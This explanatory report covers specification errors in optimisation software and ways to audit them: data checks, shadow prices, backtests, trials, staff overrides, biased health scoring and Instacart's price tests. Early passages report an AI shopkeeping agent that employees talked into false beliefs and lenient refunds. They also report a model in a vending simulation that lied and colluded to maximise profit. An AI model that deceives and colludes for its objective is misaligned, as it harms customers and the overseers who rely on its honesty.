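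Customers could also influence the agent by arguing with it, which they could not do with a solver or pricing software, although shoppers can mislead pricing software by buying more or less. Claudius received facts, requests and false claims through the same chat. One employee convinced it, without evidence, that a whole part of the company had voted to name the manager "Big Dawg".

Adding a manager, Seymour Cash, changed the form of the losses more than it stopped them. Discounts fell by about 80% and free items by half, but refunds tripled and store credits doubled. Seymour Cash approved requests for lenient treatment about eight times as often as it refused them. The number of discounts was therefore a bad proxy for the manager's performance. Anthropic found it more useful to make Claudius check prices and delivery dates with its research tools before quoting them. Prices and waiting times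 increased, but both became more realistic.

The stated goal left out some limits. An employee proposed that the shop fix a price now for onions to be bought in January, and both agents were ready to agree to 400 pounds at $0.65 a pound. The shop would have paid the customer the difference if the market price rose, and collected it if the price fell. At $0.80 a pound, the shop would have owed $60, and the deal included no payment for taking that risk. Another employee then told the agents that a 1958 American law bans such contracts. An instruction to make a profit does not list every law a shop must obey, although a human shopkeeper might not have known about this one either.

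### When the agent makes money

In Vending-Bench, a simulation by Andon Labs, language models run a vending machine business for a simulated year. IntuitionLabs' *Andon Labs' Project Vend* (2026) notes that some models build up substantial net worth. In the round published in July 2026, Claude Opus 5 achieved the best result so far, and it lied and colluded to do so, according to a TechCrunch report relayed in LampLighter's *AI Got Downright Ruthless When Told to Run a Vending Machine* (2026).

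This is close to the opposite of Claudius's failure, since a model that lies for profit may be much better at making money than one that gives away its stock. A real shop owner would also have to consider laws against price-fixing and customers who find out and stay away, possibly after the year has ended. If the instruction mentioned only profit, the simulation rewarded a bad objective, and adding the missing costs and rules might change the behaviour. If the instruction also prohibited deception, the model did not follow it, and a better-worded goal might not be enough.

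## Audits of the data and the model

The owner of an optimiser can audit its data and model before any order goes out, whether a programmer or a language model set it up. An audit is a planned check against evidence that the software did not produce, such as a supplier's invoice or a shelf count. Each audit can find only certain kinds of error, so a clean result is reassuring only about those kinds.

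### Rules for entries and units

The easiest check rejects impossible values as somebody types them, such as a negative price or a case of zero units. Target Canada added such rules only in 2014. These rules let through any wrong value that is possible. Rules that compare two fields catch more errors. A purchase cost of 0.01 is possible, but a rule that the clearance price must be below the purchase cost would have blocked that placeholder, because the clearance price was 1.

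The last digit of a 13-digit barcode number is a check digit. It is chosen so that a weighted sum of all the digits, with weights alternating between 1 and 3, is a multiple of 10. The check catches any single mistyped digit. Swapping two neighbouring digits changes the sum by twice their difference, so the check misses a swap of digits that differ by 5, such as 1 and 6. It also accepts a valid barcode that belongs to another product.

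An auditor can find a wrong unit by combining fields into a quantity with a known range. A box recorded as 20 by 15 by 10 and weighing 12 kg would have a density of 4 kg per litre if the dimensions were in centimetres. That is denser than aluminium, so the dimensions are probably in inches, which would give a density of 0.24 kg per litre. If the box weighed only 2 kg, both readings would be plausible and the auditor would miss the error.

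Checking units can also catch errors in formulas. The faulty line in the MIT notes, which omits σ from expected profit, subtracts a pure number from a number of newspapers. A programmer who wrote the unit beside each term would have seen the mismatch. But a unit check would not catch a formula that leaves out the future business lost with each missed sale, because 6 and 12 are both amounts of money per unit.

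### Comparing systems and tracing fields

Reconciliation compares two records of the same thing. If a shop's system shows an order for 10 shirts and the supplier's invoice is for 240, somebody has confused shirts with cases of 24. The comparison catches the error because the supplier counted the shirts independently. Target Canada's programs shared one set of product data, so they could all have had the same wrong width, and comparing them would not have revealed it.

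When two systems disagree, the auditor has to find out what each figure means. The most direct way is to trace the field back to the event that updates it. Suppose nobody is sure whether "confirmed_order" counts orders that suppliers have accepted or every order the shop has sent. The auditor can place a small order and watch the field. If it rises before the supplier replies, it counts orders sent.

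A trace finds misread fields that format and range checks would miss. It doesn't find typing mistakes, and it goes out of date. Vermorel argues that firms must keep revalidating what their records mean. In practice, they would have to repeat the trace after every software update or change in how staff use a field.

### Choosing what to count

A physical count compares the stock record with the shelf, but no shop can count everything every day. *Evaluating Count Prioritization Procedures for Improving Inventory Accuracy in Retail Stores* tested ways of choosing which products to count at the German drugstore chain dm. Students counted about 500 products in ten stores twice a week for eight weeks, with two people counting each product. The researchers then worked out which errors each method would have found in the third week, using only the data available beforehand.

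The records were wrong for 31% of products. If a store can count only 4% of its products, choosing them at random will find about 4% of the errors. Choosing the products with the most sales since their last count found 8.66% of the errors, and roughly two in three of the products chosen this way had a wrong record. The most that any method could have found was about 13%, because there were many more errors than counts.

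Counting the products with the lowest recorded stock was the best way to find empty shelves that the system recorded as stocked. It found 42.19% of them, over eight times as many as counting products at random, though it found fewer errors overall than random counting. In a store with 10,000 products, 100 of them missing without the system showing it, 400 counts would find about 42 of the missing products, compared with 4 if the products were chosen at random.

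Choosing what to count therefore needs its own objective. If head office judges a store by the number of errors it finds, the store should count its best sellers, but it will miss many empty shelves. Lists that took some products from each ranking worked well for finding both errors and empty shelves. They did better than lists from a probability model like the one Mersereau proposed for frozen stock, although that model was among the best methods on each individual measure. The common practice of counting whatever had gone longest without a count was relatively ineffective.

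Staff can also walk round the store and note every gap on the shelves, which takes about two hours in an average dm store. The researchers calculated that a perfect walk would have found 2.6% of the wrong records, compared with about 3% for the best lists of the same length. The walk could find only records that were too high, because an empty shelf can't hold more than the system shows.

These results come from one chain in one region. Hidden empty shelves were also rare, at 0.4% to 2.0% of products in each store, so the 42% figure rests on between 20 and 100 cases. dm already counted products that had gone unusually long without a sale, which may be why methods based on missing sales did poorly in the test. Those methods might work better in a shop that had never tried them.

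### Changing an input

A model can be wrong even when its data is right. One way to test it is to change an input and check that the answer moves in the right direction. If the newsvendor shop's unit cost rises from 4 to 5, its order should not rise, and the correct model lowers it from 113 to 104. If a programmer has swapped the shortage and leftover costs, the software instead raises the order from 87 to 96, so the test exposes the mistake without anybody having to know the right order.

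The same test would have caught one of the toy shop's two false price elasticities, +2.6, because it has the wrong sign. It would have missed the other, −3.9, which has the right sign but is far too large in magnitude.

Extreme values are useful test inputs because the right answer is often obvious. An order of zero should give zero profit, but the formula with the missing σ gives 870. If the unit cost is higher than the selling price, the order should be zero. Such tests are little help with ordinary inputs, where an order can be 10% too low without looking odd.

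An auditor can also expect a result to move in the wrong direction. Less predictable demand can call for less stock, though many people would assume it calls for more. For the shop, it does call for more at a unit cost of 4. At a unit cost of 8, a leftover loses more money than a missed sale, so raising the standard deviation of demand from 30 to 40 lowers the best order from 77 to 69. Forvis Mazars' *Model risk management*, a guide to British banking rules, advises firms to test against success criteria set in advance. Writing down the expected direction and the reason for it beforehand stops an auditor from inventing an explanation for whatever result appears.

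### What a constraint costs

Every constraint that affects a decision has an implied price, which is how much the objective would improve if the limit were one unit looser. Suppose the newsvendor shop's software has a shelf limit of 80 units. The implied price of shelf space is 3.73, because room for one more unit would add that much to expected profit. If the shelf really holds 120, the manager can see from this price that the wrong limit is worth correcting.

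The price of 3.73 for an extra unit of space applies only to a small change. Raising the order from 80 to 113 would add 63 in profit, about half of 33 times 3.73, because each additional unit is less likely to sell. The price also depends on the objective. If a missed sale really costs 12, an extra unit of space is worth 8.21, and a manager who relied on the lower figure might decide against a bigger shelf.

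When a model contains whole-number decisions, such as whether to run a production line, solvers often cannot give such prices directly. DeJans (2026), in *The Fifth Column*, describes an alternative he used at a large, unnamed manufacturer. The analyst lets the solver break a constraint by an amount s, but subtracts a penalty p × s from the profit. The higher p must be before the solution satisfies the constraint, the more the constraint costs.

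The legal price cap of 15 in the section on bad objectives is an example. With a penalty of 5 for each unit of price above the cap, the software charged 15.75. It would stay within the cap only if the penalty were at least 20, so the cap's implied price is 20. This figure is useful for planning but does not justify breaking the law.

At the manufacturer, one constraint was costing hundreds of thousands of dollars per planning cycle. It was a minimum purchase that a procurement manager had agreed with a supplier three years earlier. The manager said, "I had no idea that constraint was costing us that much," and removed it that afternoon.

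Many other limits no longer served a purpose, and DeJans calls these ghost constraints. He once watched a planner spend 45 minutes meeting a supplier's minimum that had expired two quarters earlier. A high shadow price can draw attention to such a constraint, but somebody has to read the contract to find out that it has expired. A constraint that nobody encoded has no shadow price, so if the Louisville bus model had no rule against making children cross multilane roads, a list of shadow prices would not have revealed the omission.

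### Constraints that contradict each other

Sometimes no decision satisfies every constraint, and the solver returns only the word "infeasible", which is little help in a model with thousands of constraints. Many solvers can reduce the problem to an irreducible infeasible subset, a set of constraints that cannot all hold together but would be compatible if any one of them were removed.

A program can find a set of conflicting constraints with a simple method that removes the constraints one at a time. If the remaining constraints still conflict, the program leaves the removed constraint out. If the conflict disappears, it puts the constraint back. The constraints left at the end are all needed for the conflict. The model may still contain a smaller conflicting set, and resolving one conflict may reveal another.

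DeJans gives an example with three constraints, each of which came from a different planner:

- The plant must make at least 600 units of a popular product.
- No product may exceed 40% of the plant's output.
- The plant can make at most 1,000 units in all.

Forty per cent of 1,000 is 400, so the plant cannot make the minimum of 600. The planners could lower the minimum to 400 or raise the 40% limit to 60%. If they kept both, the plant would need a capacity of 1,500. Planners had previously kept their figures in separate spreadsheets and settled such conflicts informally, for example by adjusting a forecast. After the solver listed the three constraints, the planner responsible for the product suggested moving some customer orders to the following month.

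At least one of the three figures has to change, but you can't tell from the arithmetic which one is wrong. All three could accurately state what each department wants. Constraints can also be consistent and still wrong. For example, an expired purchase minimum never appears in the subset of conflicting constraints if the plant can meet it.

An auditor can also use the method to find out why the software rejected a plan that somebody prefers. The auditor adds the plan as a constraint and looks at what it conflicts with. In an example from Gurobi's *Defending Your Model*, somebody wants to ship 50 units from Denver to New York. New York would then need nothing from Detroit, so all 50 of Detroit's units would have to go to Seattle, where demand is only 10.

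DeJans reports that the new system produced more than 40,000 extra units a year and nearly $400 million in additional profit over two years. He works for Gurobi, which sells solvers, and does not compare the results with what the firm would have achieved without the system. The figures also cover the whole change from spreadsheets to optimisation, so they don't show how much of the gain came from the checks on constraints. Readers can verify the contradiction in the example of the three constraints without relying on these figures.

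### Reading the strangest orders

A planner at a chain that orders 10,000 products every night cannot read every order, but can read the twenty strangest. In *Experimental Optimization*, Vermorel recommends running the software, looking for "insane" decisions and investigating their causes. Often the cause is a wrong cost or reward in the objective. The team corrects it and reruns the software, repeating the process until no insane decisions remain. Lokad adds that such decisions can reveal missing constraints and data fields.

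The top of the list is an efficient place to look for errors because an optimiser favours whatever its model overrates. The product with a false cost of 0.01 would appear there, whereas a random sample of twenty of the 10,000 products would have a one in 500 chance of including it.

The list of strange orders should also include products that used to sell steadily and now have neither sales nor orders. These frozen products would otherwise be missed, because they have no order to check. Errors that affect every product by a similar amount are harder to find, since no order stands out if all of them are 10% too low.

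An order that looks wrong may be correct. For tins that keep from day to day, the newsvendor shop should stock up to about 164 units, although it sells only 100 on an average day. A planner used to fresh food might think this absurd and cap the order at 120, so it is important to find the cause of a strange order before changing anything. A cap would also make a real error harder to notice without correcting it, because it would reduce an order of 50,000 units to 120, which looks only slightly high.

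Planners at the manufacturer found a bad objective this way when they read the proposed plans. The model maximised profit by moving production between products from month to month, and neither the plants nor their suppliers could have coped with the changes. No constraint prevented this, because the planners had always smoothed production by hand and considered it common sense. DeJans changed the model to maximise profit first, and then to choose the steadiest plan among those with nearly the highest profit.

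DeJans also gave planners several plans to choose from, all within a few per cent of the best. One cost 0.3% of the margin but avoided a troublesome change of production set-up. When a planner chooses a slightly less profitable plan, the choice can reveal a cost missing from the objective, but it can also reflect office politics. DeJans warns that people who dislike a model's answer may add constraints until they get the answer they want.

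Some faults appear only when events are unpredictable and people don't follow the plan exactly. INFORMS's *Supply Chain and Manufacturing* (2018) describes a transport company that caused chaos at a large facility by introducing software to assign work without testing it under realistic conditions. The article recommends trying an optimiser in a simulation first. A simulation can expose a plan with too little slack, but if it also sets the cost of a missed sale at 6, the order of 113 will still look correct.

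### An audit of the newsvendor shop

Suppose the newsvendor shop has two errors. A missed sale costs it 12, but the software's formula uses only the lost margin of 6. The supplier has also switched from cases of six to cases of four, and nobody has updated the product file. The software calculates a need for about 113 units and orders 19 cases, which would have held 114 units at the old case size but now hold 76.

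| Errors present | Cases ordered | Units that arrive | Daily cost of shortages and leftovers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 19 | 76 | 342 |
| Wrong case size only | 21 | 84 | 276 |
| Missing cost only | 28 | 112 | 140 |
| Neither | 31 | 124 | 126 |

The auditor starts with the data. The entry rule accepts a case size of 6 because that is a normal value. The list of unusual orders doesn't reveal a problem either, because the shop has always ordered about 19 cases.

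The supplier's invoice charges for 76 units at 4 each, or 304, but the shop's system calculates a charge of 456. If the supplier charged by the case, both records would show 19 cases and comparing them would not reveal the error. A stock count still would, because staff record deliveries by the case and each morning the system shows 38 more units than the shelf holds. Theft is unlikely to account for exactly a third of every delivery, so the auditor suspects the case size and checks it by opening a case.

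With the file corrected, the software orders 28 cases and the daily cost falls from 342 to 140. The auditor then checks every remaining field. The unit cost of 4, the selling price of 10 and the clearance price of 1 match the invoices and the till, and past demand is also correct. The shop still loses about 14 a day because the model omits the cost of losing a customer. No data check could have found this omission, since no field contains that cost. An auditor who recalculated the shortage cost as price minus unit cost would get 6 and conclude that the formula was right.

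The tests of the model pass as well. The target falls when the unit cost rises, and setting the selling price to 12 raises it to 118. No constraints contradict each other, and an order of 28 cases looks ordinary. Programs such as OptArgus, which compare a formulation with its written description, would report no error if the description also said to maximise the profit on each day's sales.

Two approaches could still find the error. The auditor could run the newsvendor rule backwards, as in the example of the 98% target, and tell the owner that the software treats a missed sale as costing 6. An owner who has seen regular customers leave for a competitor might object. The auditor could also try a directional test, checking that the order rises when disappointed customers become more likely to switch shops, and would discover that the model has no input for that likelihood. But both approaches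 depend on somebody thinking of lost customers, and neither shows that the right figure is 12.

### What the rules require of banks and shops

Banks have the most developed official guidance on checking models. In the United States, the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management*, issued jointly with two other regulators, replaced the 2011 guidance on 17 April 2026. It sets no enforceable standards, and a bank will not face supervisory criticism solely for not following it. Regulators can still act if poor management of models leads to unsafe practices or breaks the law.

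The guidance recommends starting with a clear statement of what a model is for. Developers should test the model with alternative assumptions and assess the quality of its data. Validation should cover the design as well as the results. The bank should also arrange "effective challenge", criticism from experts who are independent of the developers and influential enough to get the model changed. The same principles apply to models bought from suppliers, even if the supplier keeps the code secret.

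According to one passage, even a sound model with accurate outputs can be risky if a bank misuses it. This describes specification errors well, including Zillow's use of an estimate of a home's current value to decide what to pay for it when the company would not sell it until months later.

The guidance is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It excludes simple spreadsheet arithmetic and fixed rules with no statistical or economic theory behind them, so a wrong case size in a spreadsheet might fall outside it. It also excludes generative AI and AI agents. In *Model Risk Management* (2026), the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), one of the three regulators, said all three would soon ask for comments on banks' use of such systems.

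In November the OCC published a separate framework, *Super Intelligence* (2026), for examiners assessing banks' AI. Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) explains that the OCC uses the term for what others call artificial intelligence. The framework creates no new expectations for banks, but it allows them to classify uses of AI by their possible consequences and the degree of human oversight instead of by how advanced the technology is.

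Canada's approach is closer to the data checks described above. OSFI, the country's financial regulator, will expect institutions to document where their data came from and to check the data regularly for outliers, missing values and inconsistencies once its *Guideline E-23* takes effect on 1 May 2027. Reviewers independent of the developers should also confirm that each model is "properly specified". Under *SS1/23* (2023), Britain's Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) has expected independent validation since May 2024 from banks that use approved internal models to calculate their capital requirements. The PRA's *LIAF01/26* (2026) amended *SS1/23* in April to give newly approved banks twelve months to comply.

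All of these documents apply to financial firms, and there seems to be no equivalent for the software that orders a shop's stock or sets its prices. The closest rule in the dm study is the chain's legal obligation to count every product at least once a year. The count catches wrong stock records, but a frozen product could stay off the shelf for months before it is counted. The rule does not require the chain to check its case sizes, demand model or objective.

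## Audits that compare decisions with outcomes

The newsvendor shop's data and formulas passed every check, but its software still treated a missed sale as costing 6 instead of 12. The shop's results won't reveal this error if the owner scores them with the same formula. The order of 113 units would score higher in the profit report than the better order of 125, and ten more years of reports would only make the owner more confident in the smaller order.

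To see the error, the owner has to look at something the software doesn't optimise, such as how many regular customers return or what the whole shop earns over six months.

### Backtests

A backtest applies a decision rule to past records to estimate what the rule would have earned. It costs little and risks nothing, and it can show that a rule would have overfilled a warehouse or exceeded a budget. But any errors in the records carry over into the estimate.

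Suppose the shop ordered 100 units every day last year, so its records show no day with sales above 100. In a backtest, orders of 100 and 113 both sell an average of 88 units a day, but the larger order leaves 13 more unsold. The estimated profit therefore falls from 492 to 453 a day, although the real profit would have risen to 502. An order of 100 has the highest estimated profit of any order size, but an order of 90 would have had the highest if the shop had ordered 90 every day.

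Analysts often test a model on data they held back when fitting it. This guards against mistaking noise for a pattern, but the held-back data usually have the same faults as the rest. The toy shop cut its price in every holiday week, which gave its software a false elasticity of −3.9. A model fitted to three years of those records would forecast the fourth almost perfectly, because the shop cut its price in the holidays that year too. The forecast would fail if the shop charged 8 in a normal week, but the records contain no such week to test it on.

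Backtests leave out how other people would have responded to different decisions. Past sales, for example, reflect competitors' reactions to the old prices. Cadahia Delgado warns that estimates from past data may become unreliable once a system starts setting prices itself.

### Trials across shops and products

A chain can avoid these problems with a randomised trial. It picks some shops at random to follow a new rule, keeps the others on the old one, and compares the results. Because the choice is random, a heatwave or a public holiday should affect both groups about equally. The trial can show that a model's decisions lose money even if nobody knows what is wrong with the model.

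The chain still has to count future business as well as each day's profit on the item, and it needs enough shops. Suppose shops' average daily profits vary with a standard deviation of 30 for reasons unrelated to the order. The chain would then need about 105 shops in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting, at the usual 5% significance level, the true gain of 11.6 a day from ordering 125 units instead of 113. A handful would be enough to detect the loss of 89 a day from the 98% in-stock target. Expensive errors are therefore much easier to detect in a trial than small ones, although 11.6 a day adds up to more than 4 million a year for a chain of 1,000 shops.

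A chain with few shops may prefer to randomise products rather than shops, but products in the same shop can affect one another's sales. Suppose a price cut on strawberry yoghurt raises its sales by 30 pots, 20 of them to customers who would otherwise have bought raspberry. If raspberry yoghurt is the comparison, its sales fall by 20 pots and the trial shows a difference of 50, although the shop has sold only 10 more pots in total.

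Competitors can also distort a comparison between two regions if they respond to a test price in one by changing their prices in both. Cadahia Delgado advises choosing regions far enough apart to prevent this. His simulations suggest that a pilot of his pricing system would need 12 to 30 independently assigned units.

### Is the demand model good enough?

A firm that has already charged many different prices may be able to test its model without a new trial. *Testing the Validity of a Demand Model* (Besbes, Phillips and Zeevi, 2010) proposes a way to check whether a model leads to a good enough price, even if its demand curve fits the data badly.

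The analyst first fits the model and calculates its best price. The next step is to estimate the profit per customer at every price directly from the records, by averaging the profit from past offers at similar prices. This estimate doesn't assume any particular demand curve. The analyst then calculates the gap

Δ = highest estimated profit at any price − estimated profit at the model's price.

If chance could easily produce a gap of that size, the model passes. A model is harder to reject when sales are noisy or when the firm has made few offers near the best price. It is also harder to reject when the profit curve is flat around its peak, because a slightly wrong price then reduces profit only a little.

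Besbes, Phillips and Zeevi compared their test with a conventional test of how well the curve fits. These are the results of simulations with 500 past offers each:

| Assumed demand curve | Rejected by the test of fit | Rejected by the test of the decision |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 3.0% | 8.2% |
| Wrong, but its price earns nearly the best profit | 98.6% | 12.8% |
| Wrong, and its price loses substantial profit | 100% | 91.4% |

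The researchers also used records from an online car lender, where the price is the interest rate. They modelled the chance that a customer accepts an offer with a logit, a standard S-shaped curve. In eight sets of used-car loans, the test of fit rejected the curve four times and the test of the decision rejected it once. Three of the four badly fitting curves therefore led to a rate that the records could not distinguish from the best one. This result may not hold for the lender's actual profits, because the researchers had to assume a cost of funds and leave out the risk of default.

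The paper stresses that passing the test does not prove that the model or its price is right, and a firm with few records will pass easily. The test is also misleading if prices changed along with demand. In the toy shop's records, a price of 8 earned 720 a week and a price of 10 earned 500, so the test would favour 8, even though 8 earns only 360 in a normal week.

The paper outlines a version for the newsvendor problem that uses past orders and the profit from each. It avoids censored demand, because the shop knows what it earned from an order even if it doesn't know how many customers it turned away. But a shop that always ordered 100 has no other order sizes to compare. Recorded profit also leaves out lost future business, so software that orders 113 would pass.

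### When a price change is worth making

Even an inaccurate recommendation can improve on the current price. The shop with a unit cost of 12 and demand of 200 − 10p earns most at a price of 16. Suppose it currently charges 14 and earns 120 a week.

| Recommended price | Weekly profit |
|---|---|
| 15 | 150 |
| 16 | 160 |
| 17 | 150 |
| 18 | 120 |
| 19 | 70 |

The best change is an increase of 2. The shop gains from any increase below 4, and an increase of exactly 4 leaves profit unchanged. If profit follows a parabola, the gain from a recommended change m is proportional to m × (2d − m), where d is the best change.

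Cadahia Delgado extends this to many products at once, measuring price changes in percentages. He defines a calibration slope, which is roughly how much the best change rises, on average, for each extra percentage point of recommended change. Acting on the recommendations beats keeping the old prices only if the slope is above one half. In his simulations, this rule correctly predicted whether the recommendations would beat the old prices in 37 of 38 groups of products. However, he derived the rule after running the simulations, and he built the simulated markets himself.

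A firm can't calculate this slope from ordinary sales records, because the true best price is unknown. Price experiments could provide an estimate.

The earlier check on supermarket data, which gave a slope of 0.22, used data from Dominick's Finer Foods. Cadahia Delgado used estimates from one period to forecast how sales would respond to 10,676 price changes in the next. The forecasts were worse than assuming that customers would not respond. The slope of 0.22 is not comparable with the threshold of one half, because it relates actual to predicted changes in sales, whereas the rule relates the best price changes to the recommended ones. The chain chose the price changes itself, so this was not an experiment, but the result is still good evidence against trusting such estimates for individual products.

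Cadahia Delgado argues that the errors that survive in a carefully built system are usually unstated assumptions about its surroundings. He turned seven of them into checks:

| Assumption | Check |
|---|---|
| The price did not affect the other factors that the model adjusts for. | Analysts must declare when each factor was set, or the program stops. |
| Changes in cost affect sales only through the firm's own price. | See whether costs move together with competitors' prices. |
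| The comparison group did not react to the price change. | See whether its prices shifted more than they do around false dates. |
| No other system is influencing the same sales. | Look for sales drives near the end of a quota period. |
| A 95% interval contains the true elasticity 95% of the time. | Count how often it does in a simulated market. The answer was 48%. |
| The data support a separate estimate for each product. | See how much the error falls when products are pooled. It fell by up to two thirds. |
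| Thresholds set for one market work in others. | Keep the thresholds and change the simulated market. They did not work reliably. |

A firm can run the first four checks on its own data, but the other three need a simulation in which the true answer is known. The check for sales drives is useful because staff chasing a monthly target may offer discounts and push sales at the same time. Software that attributes all the extra sales to the discounts will overstate how much customers respond to price.

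The system failed 19 of the 30 tests that Cadahia Delgado set in advance and passed 10, and one did not apply. He says that most of the failures were not malfunctions, because it is useful to show that a method can't recover the truth from unsuitable data. But he accepts one failure as a real drawback. When products had data good enough to support an estimate, the system still withheld price changes far more often than his limit of 20%.

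| | First simulated market | Second simulated market |
|---|---|---|
| Withheld despite usable data | 52% | 87% |
| Profit forgone by never changing prices | 17.1% | 6.4% |
| Profit forgone by always acting | 5.2% | 2.7% |
| Profit forgone by the system | 15.0% | 5.6% |
| Harmful changes when always acting | 9.9% | 35.7% |
| Harmful changes by the system | 0.2% | 3.6% |

A firm that counted only harmful changes would think the system excellent, but the system earned little more profit than never changing a price would have. In the second market, a rule that acted at random, and just as rarely, would have made harmful changes in 5.0% of cases, so most of the system's safety there came from acting rarely. Caution helped more in a variant of the first market with much stronger responses to price, where the system gave up 8.7% of profit, compared with 12.7% for always acting.

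### When staff override the software

Staff who override a recommendation may have information the software lacks, or they may prefer their old way of working. The override rate alone doesn't show which reason applies. In *Believing in Analytics*, Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca (2023) investigated why staff overrode the software that recommends clearance-sale prices at Zara, a Spanish fashion chain.

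A 2008 pilot of the software in two countries raised clearance revenue by 5.8%. Yet in the winter 2010 sale, managers followed only 61.0% of its recommendations in countries where Zara owned the stores, and 46.4% in franchise countries.

Managers seemed to override the software out of habit. Before Zara had it, they cut a price when the stock seemed unlikely to run out by the end of the sale, and they merged price groups to reduce the number of decisions. The software's median recommendation was no price cut, but the managers' median decision was a cut of about 20%. Each extra week that the stock would take to sell out made an override about one percentage point more likely. In countries with Zara's own stores, managers also overrode more often when they had more price groups to handle, which is consistent with the old habit. Franchise managers overrode slightly less often when they had more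 groups. Conflicting incentives are an unlikely explanation, since managers' pay rose with the revenue that the software was maximising.

In 2011 Zara began showing managers how much revenue they were achieving, with no clear effect. In 2012 it added each manager's revenue figure from the same week of the previous year. The share of recommendations that franchise managers followed then rose by about 9.5 percentage points relative to the share followed by managers of Zara's own stores. A reference figure would probably not have persuaded managers who were overriding the software because of local knowledge. However, Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca call these results preliminary because Zara changed the screens everywhere at once.

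The study also does not measure what each override earned. The pilot counted as a success because it increased revenue, which is the software's objective. Revenue is a reasonable goal for clothes the company has already paid for. But if unsold clothes cost more to store or ship than the software assumed, managers may have been partly right to clear them early.

Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca also cite cases, including one in hydropower, where people departed from an algorithm that had left out relevant costs or incentives. Developers improved those algorithms once they understood why people had departed from them.

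An auditor can first look at what the overrides have in common. If they follow an old rule of thumb across every product, habit is the more likely cause. If they cluster around bulky goods or the week of a local festival, the model may be missing a relevant cost or fact. For a stronger test, the firm can apply a random half of the overrides and keep the software's decision for the rest. When it compares the results, it should again include effects that the software's objective leaves out.

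### Health software that predicted the wrong thing

People who can override software may still do little to correct a bad objective. One example is health software that used the predicted cost of patients' care as a proxy for their need. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examines its use at a large US academic hospital that offered extra care to patients with complex needs. The hospital automatically selected patients with scores above the 97th percentile and asked doctors to consider those above the 55th.

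The software predicted costs well. Black and white patients with the same score went on to have about the same costs. In the top 5% of scores, for example, costs averaged $35,541 for Black patients and $34,059 for white patients. Obermeyer and colleagues then compared the scores with patients' health and found that, at the threshold for automatic selection, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions and white patients had 3.8.

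The explanation was that hospitals and insurers spent less on Black patients who were equally ill, by $1,801 a year for the same number of conditions. An accurate forecast of cost therefore understated their need. The researchers measured the effect of correcting this in three ways:

| Measure | Before | After | Correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black share of automatically selected patients | 17.7% | 46.5% | A simulation swapped healthier white patients for sicker Black patients until those at the threshold were equally ill. |
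| Black share of the highest-scoring 3% | 14.1% | 26.7% | A new model predicted chronic conditions instead of cost. |
| Extra chronic conditions among Black patients with the same scores as white patients | 48,772 | 7,758 | The score combined predicted health with predicted cost. |

The 26.7% is a better guide than the 46.5% to what a model can achieve when it has to predict illness, because the simulation behind the 46.5% used data on how ill each patient actually was. The last row uses national data on about 3.7 million patients from the software's manufacturer. The manufacturer confirmed the original finding and worked with the researchers on a solution that reduced the number of extra conditions by 84%.

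Doctors had corrected very little. Of the patients who joined the programme, 19.2% were Black. Choosing at random among patients with similar scores would have given 18.3%, while choosing those with the worst predicted health at each score would have given 26.9%.

The number of chronic conditions is also a proxy, because the programme aimed to help those who would benefit most and the study did not measure benefit. The study shows that cost was a poor stand-in for illness. This is enough reason to reject the old objective, but it does not prove that the new one is best.

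Obermeyer and colleagues were independent of the manufacturer but had the software's inputs, scores and objective, and records of the patients' outcomes. They write that without access to the data and objective, researchers can only guess why such disparities arise.

### Testing Instacart's prices from outside

Consumer groups had no such access when they investigated Instacart, an American grocery delivery service. *Same Cart, Different Price* (Groundwork Collaborative, 2025) describes tests that the group ran with Consumer Reports and More Perfect Union, involving 437 shoppers in four cities. Volunteers looked up the same products at the same store at the same time and took screenshots of the prices (Gardner and Gedye, *Same Cart Different Price*, 2026). At a Seattle store, a box of crackers cost $3.99 for some shoppers and $4.89 for others (6abc, *Instacart responds to new report on grocery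 store price experiments*, 2025).

The volunteers shopped at the same time and store, so price changes during the day or differences between branches could not explain why they saw different prices. But the volunteers came from the groups' own members and supporters, so they may not represent Instacart's customers as a whole.

The groups published their findings on 9 December 2025. Instacart said the tests helped retailers keep goods affordable, according to KSL's *Instacart's AI technology is hiking prices as much as 20%*. On 22 December, Instacart announced it was ending the programme. Groundwork Collaborative's *Facing Backlash and FTC Probe, Instacart Ends Pricing Experiments* (2025) credits the report for this decision and mentions an investigation by the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency. The report had also prompted action in Congress.

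Different prices alone do not reveal the software's objective. Fortune's *Instacart ends a program that tested how much shoppers would pay* (2025) says that the programme was meant to help retailers learn what customers would pay. Software could do this by assigning prices at random, like the small random price changes that can correct a false elasticity. It could also charge more to people predicted to pay more. Either method could produce the two cracker prices in a single test.

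The difference matters for the groups' estimate that the practice could cost a family as much as $1,200 a year. If the software picks one of the two prices at random each time, a shopper who buys the crackers every week will spend about $231 a year, typically give or take about $3. If the software always charges each shopper the same price, some will spend $254 a year and others $207. Investigators could distinguish these cases by following the same accounts for several weeks. They could also create accounts that differed in only one respect, such as purchase history, to see what the software responded to.

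Retailers that end the tests lose a source of evidence about how customers respond to prices. They could instead vary prices between stores, as many already do. Customers at the same store would then pay the same prices, but the retailer would need enough stores to separate the effect of price from local differences.

Someone who can see every price might still not be able to work out the objective. Suppose a shop faces demand of 200 − 10p at price p and charges 13. It could be maximising profit with a unit cost of 6, giving revenue and profit equal weight with a unit cost of 12, or copying a competitor.

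Price changes are more informative. If the unit cost rises by 2, the first shop will raise its price to 14 and the second to 13.50, while the third will stay at 13 unless its competitor changes its price. An outsider could use this to rule out some objectives, but would need to know how much the cost had risen and that demand had stayed the same.

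## Whether these are the failures that AI alignment is about

AI alignment is the field that tries to make AI systems do what their developers and users intend. Some of its researchers fear failures that would leave people unable to control the systems they depend on, while other writers think the ordinary errors that firms already make deserve more of the worry. Many of the systems that worry alignment researchers contain no formula stating what they maximise. A shop's pricing software does contain one, and somebody at the shop can read it in the program, though an outsider may be unable to tell what the software maximises.

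### The case for ordinary errors

The argument has three premises.

1. The documented losses from optimisation software came from wrong goals, wrong models and misread data, often made worse by bad management.
2. None of these losses needed a machine with aims of its own.
3. Ordinary engineering, such as audits, limits and trials, can find and correct such errors.

According to this argument, if all three premises are true, ordinary specification errors are the main hazard and should get most of the attention. Target Canada, the Louisville buses and Zillow all fit the first two premises. The model that lied and colluded to run a vending machine profitably is a possible exception, but it did so in a simulation.

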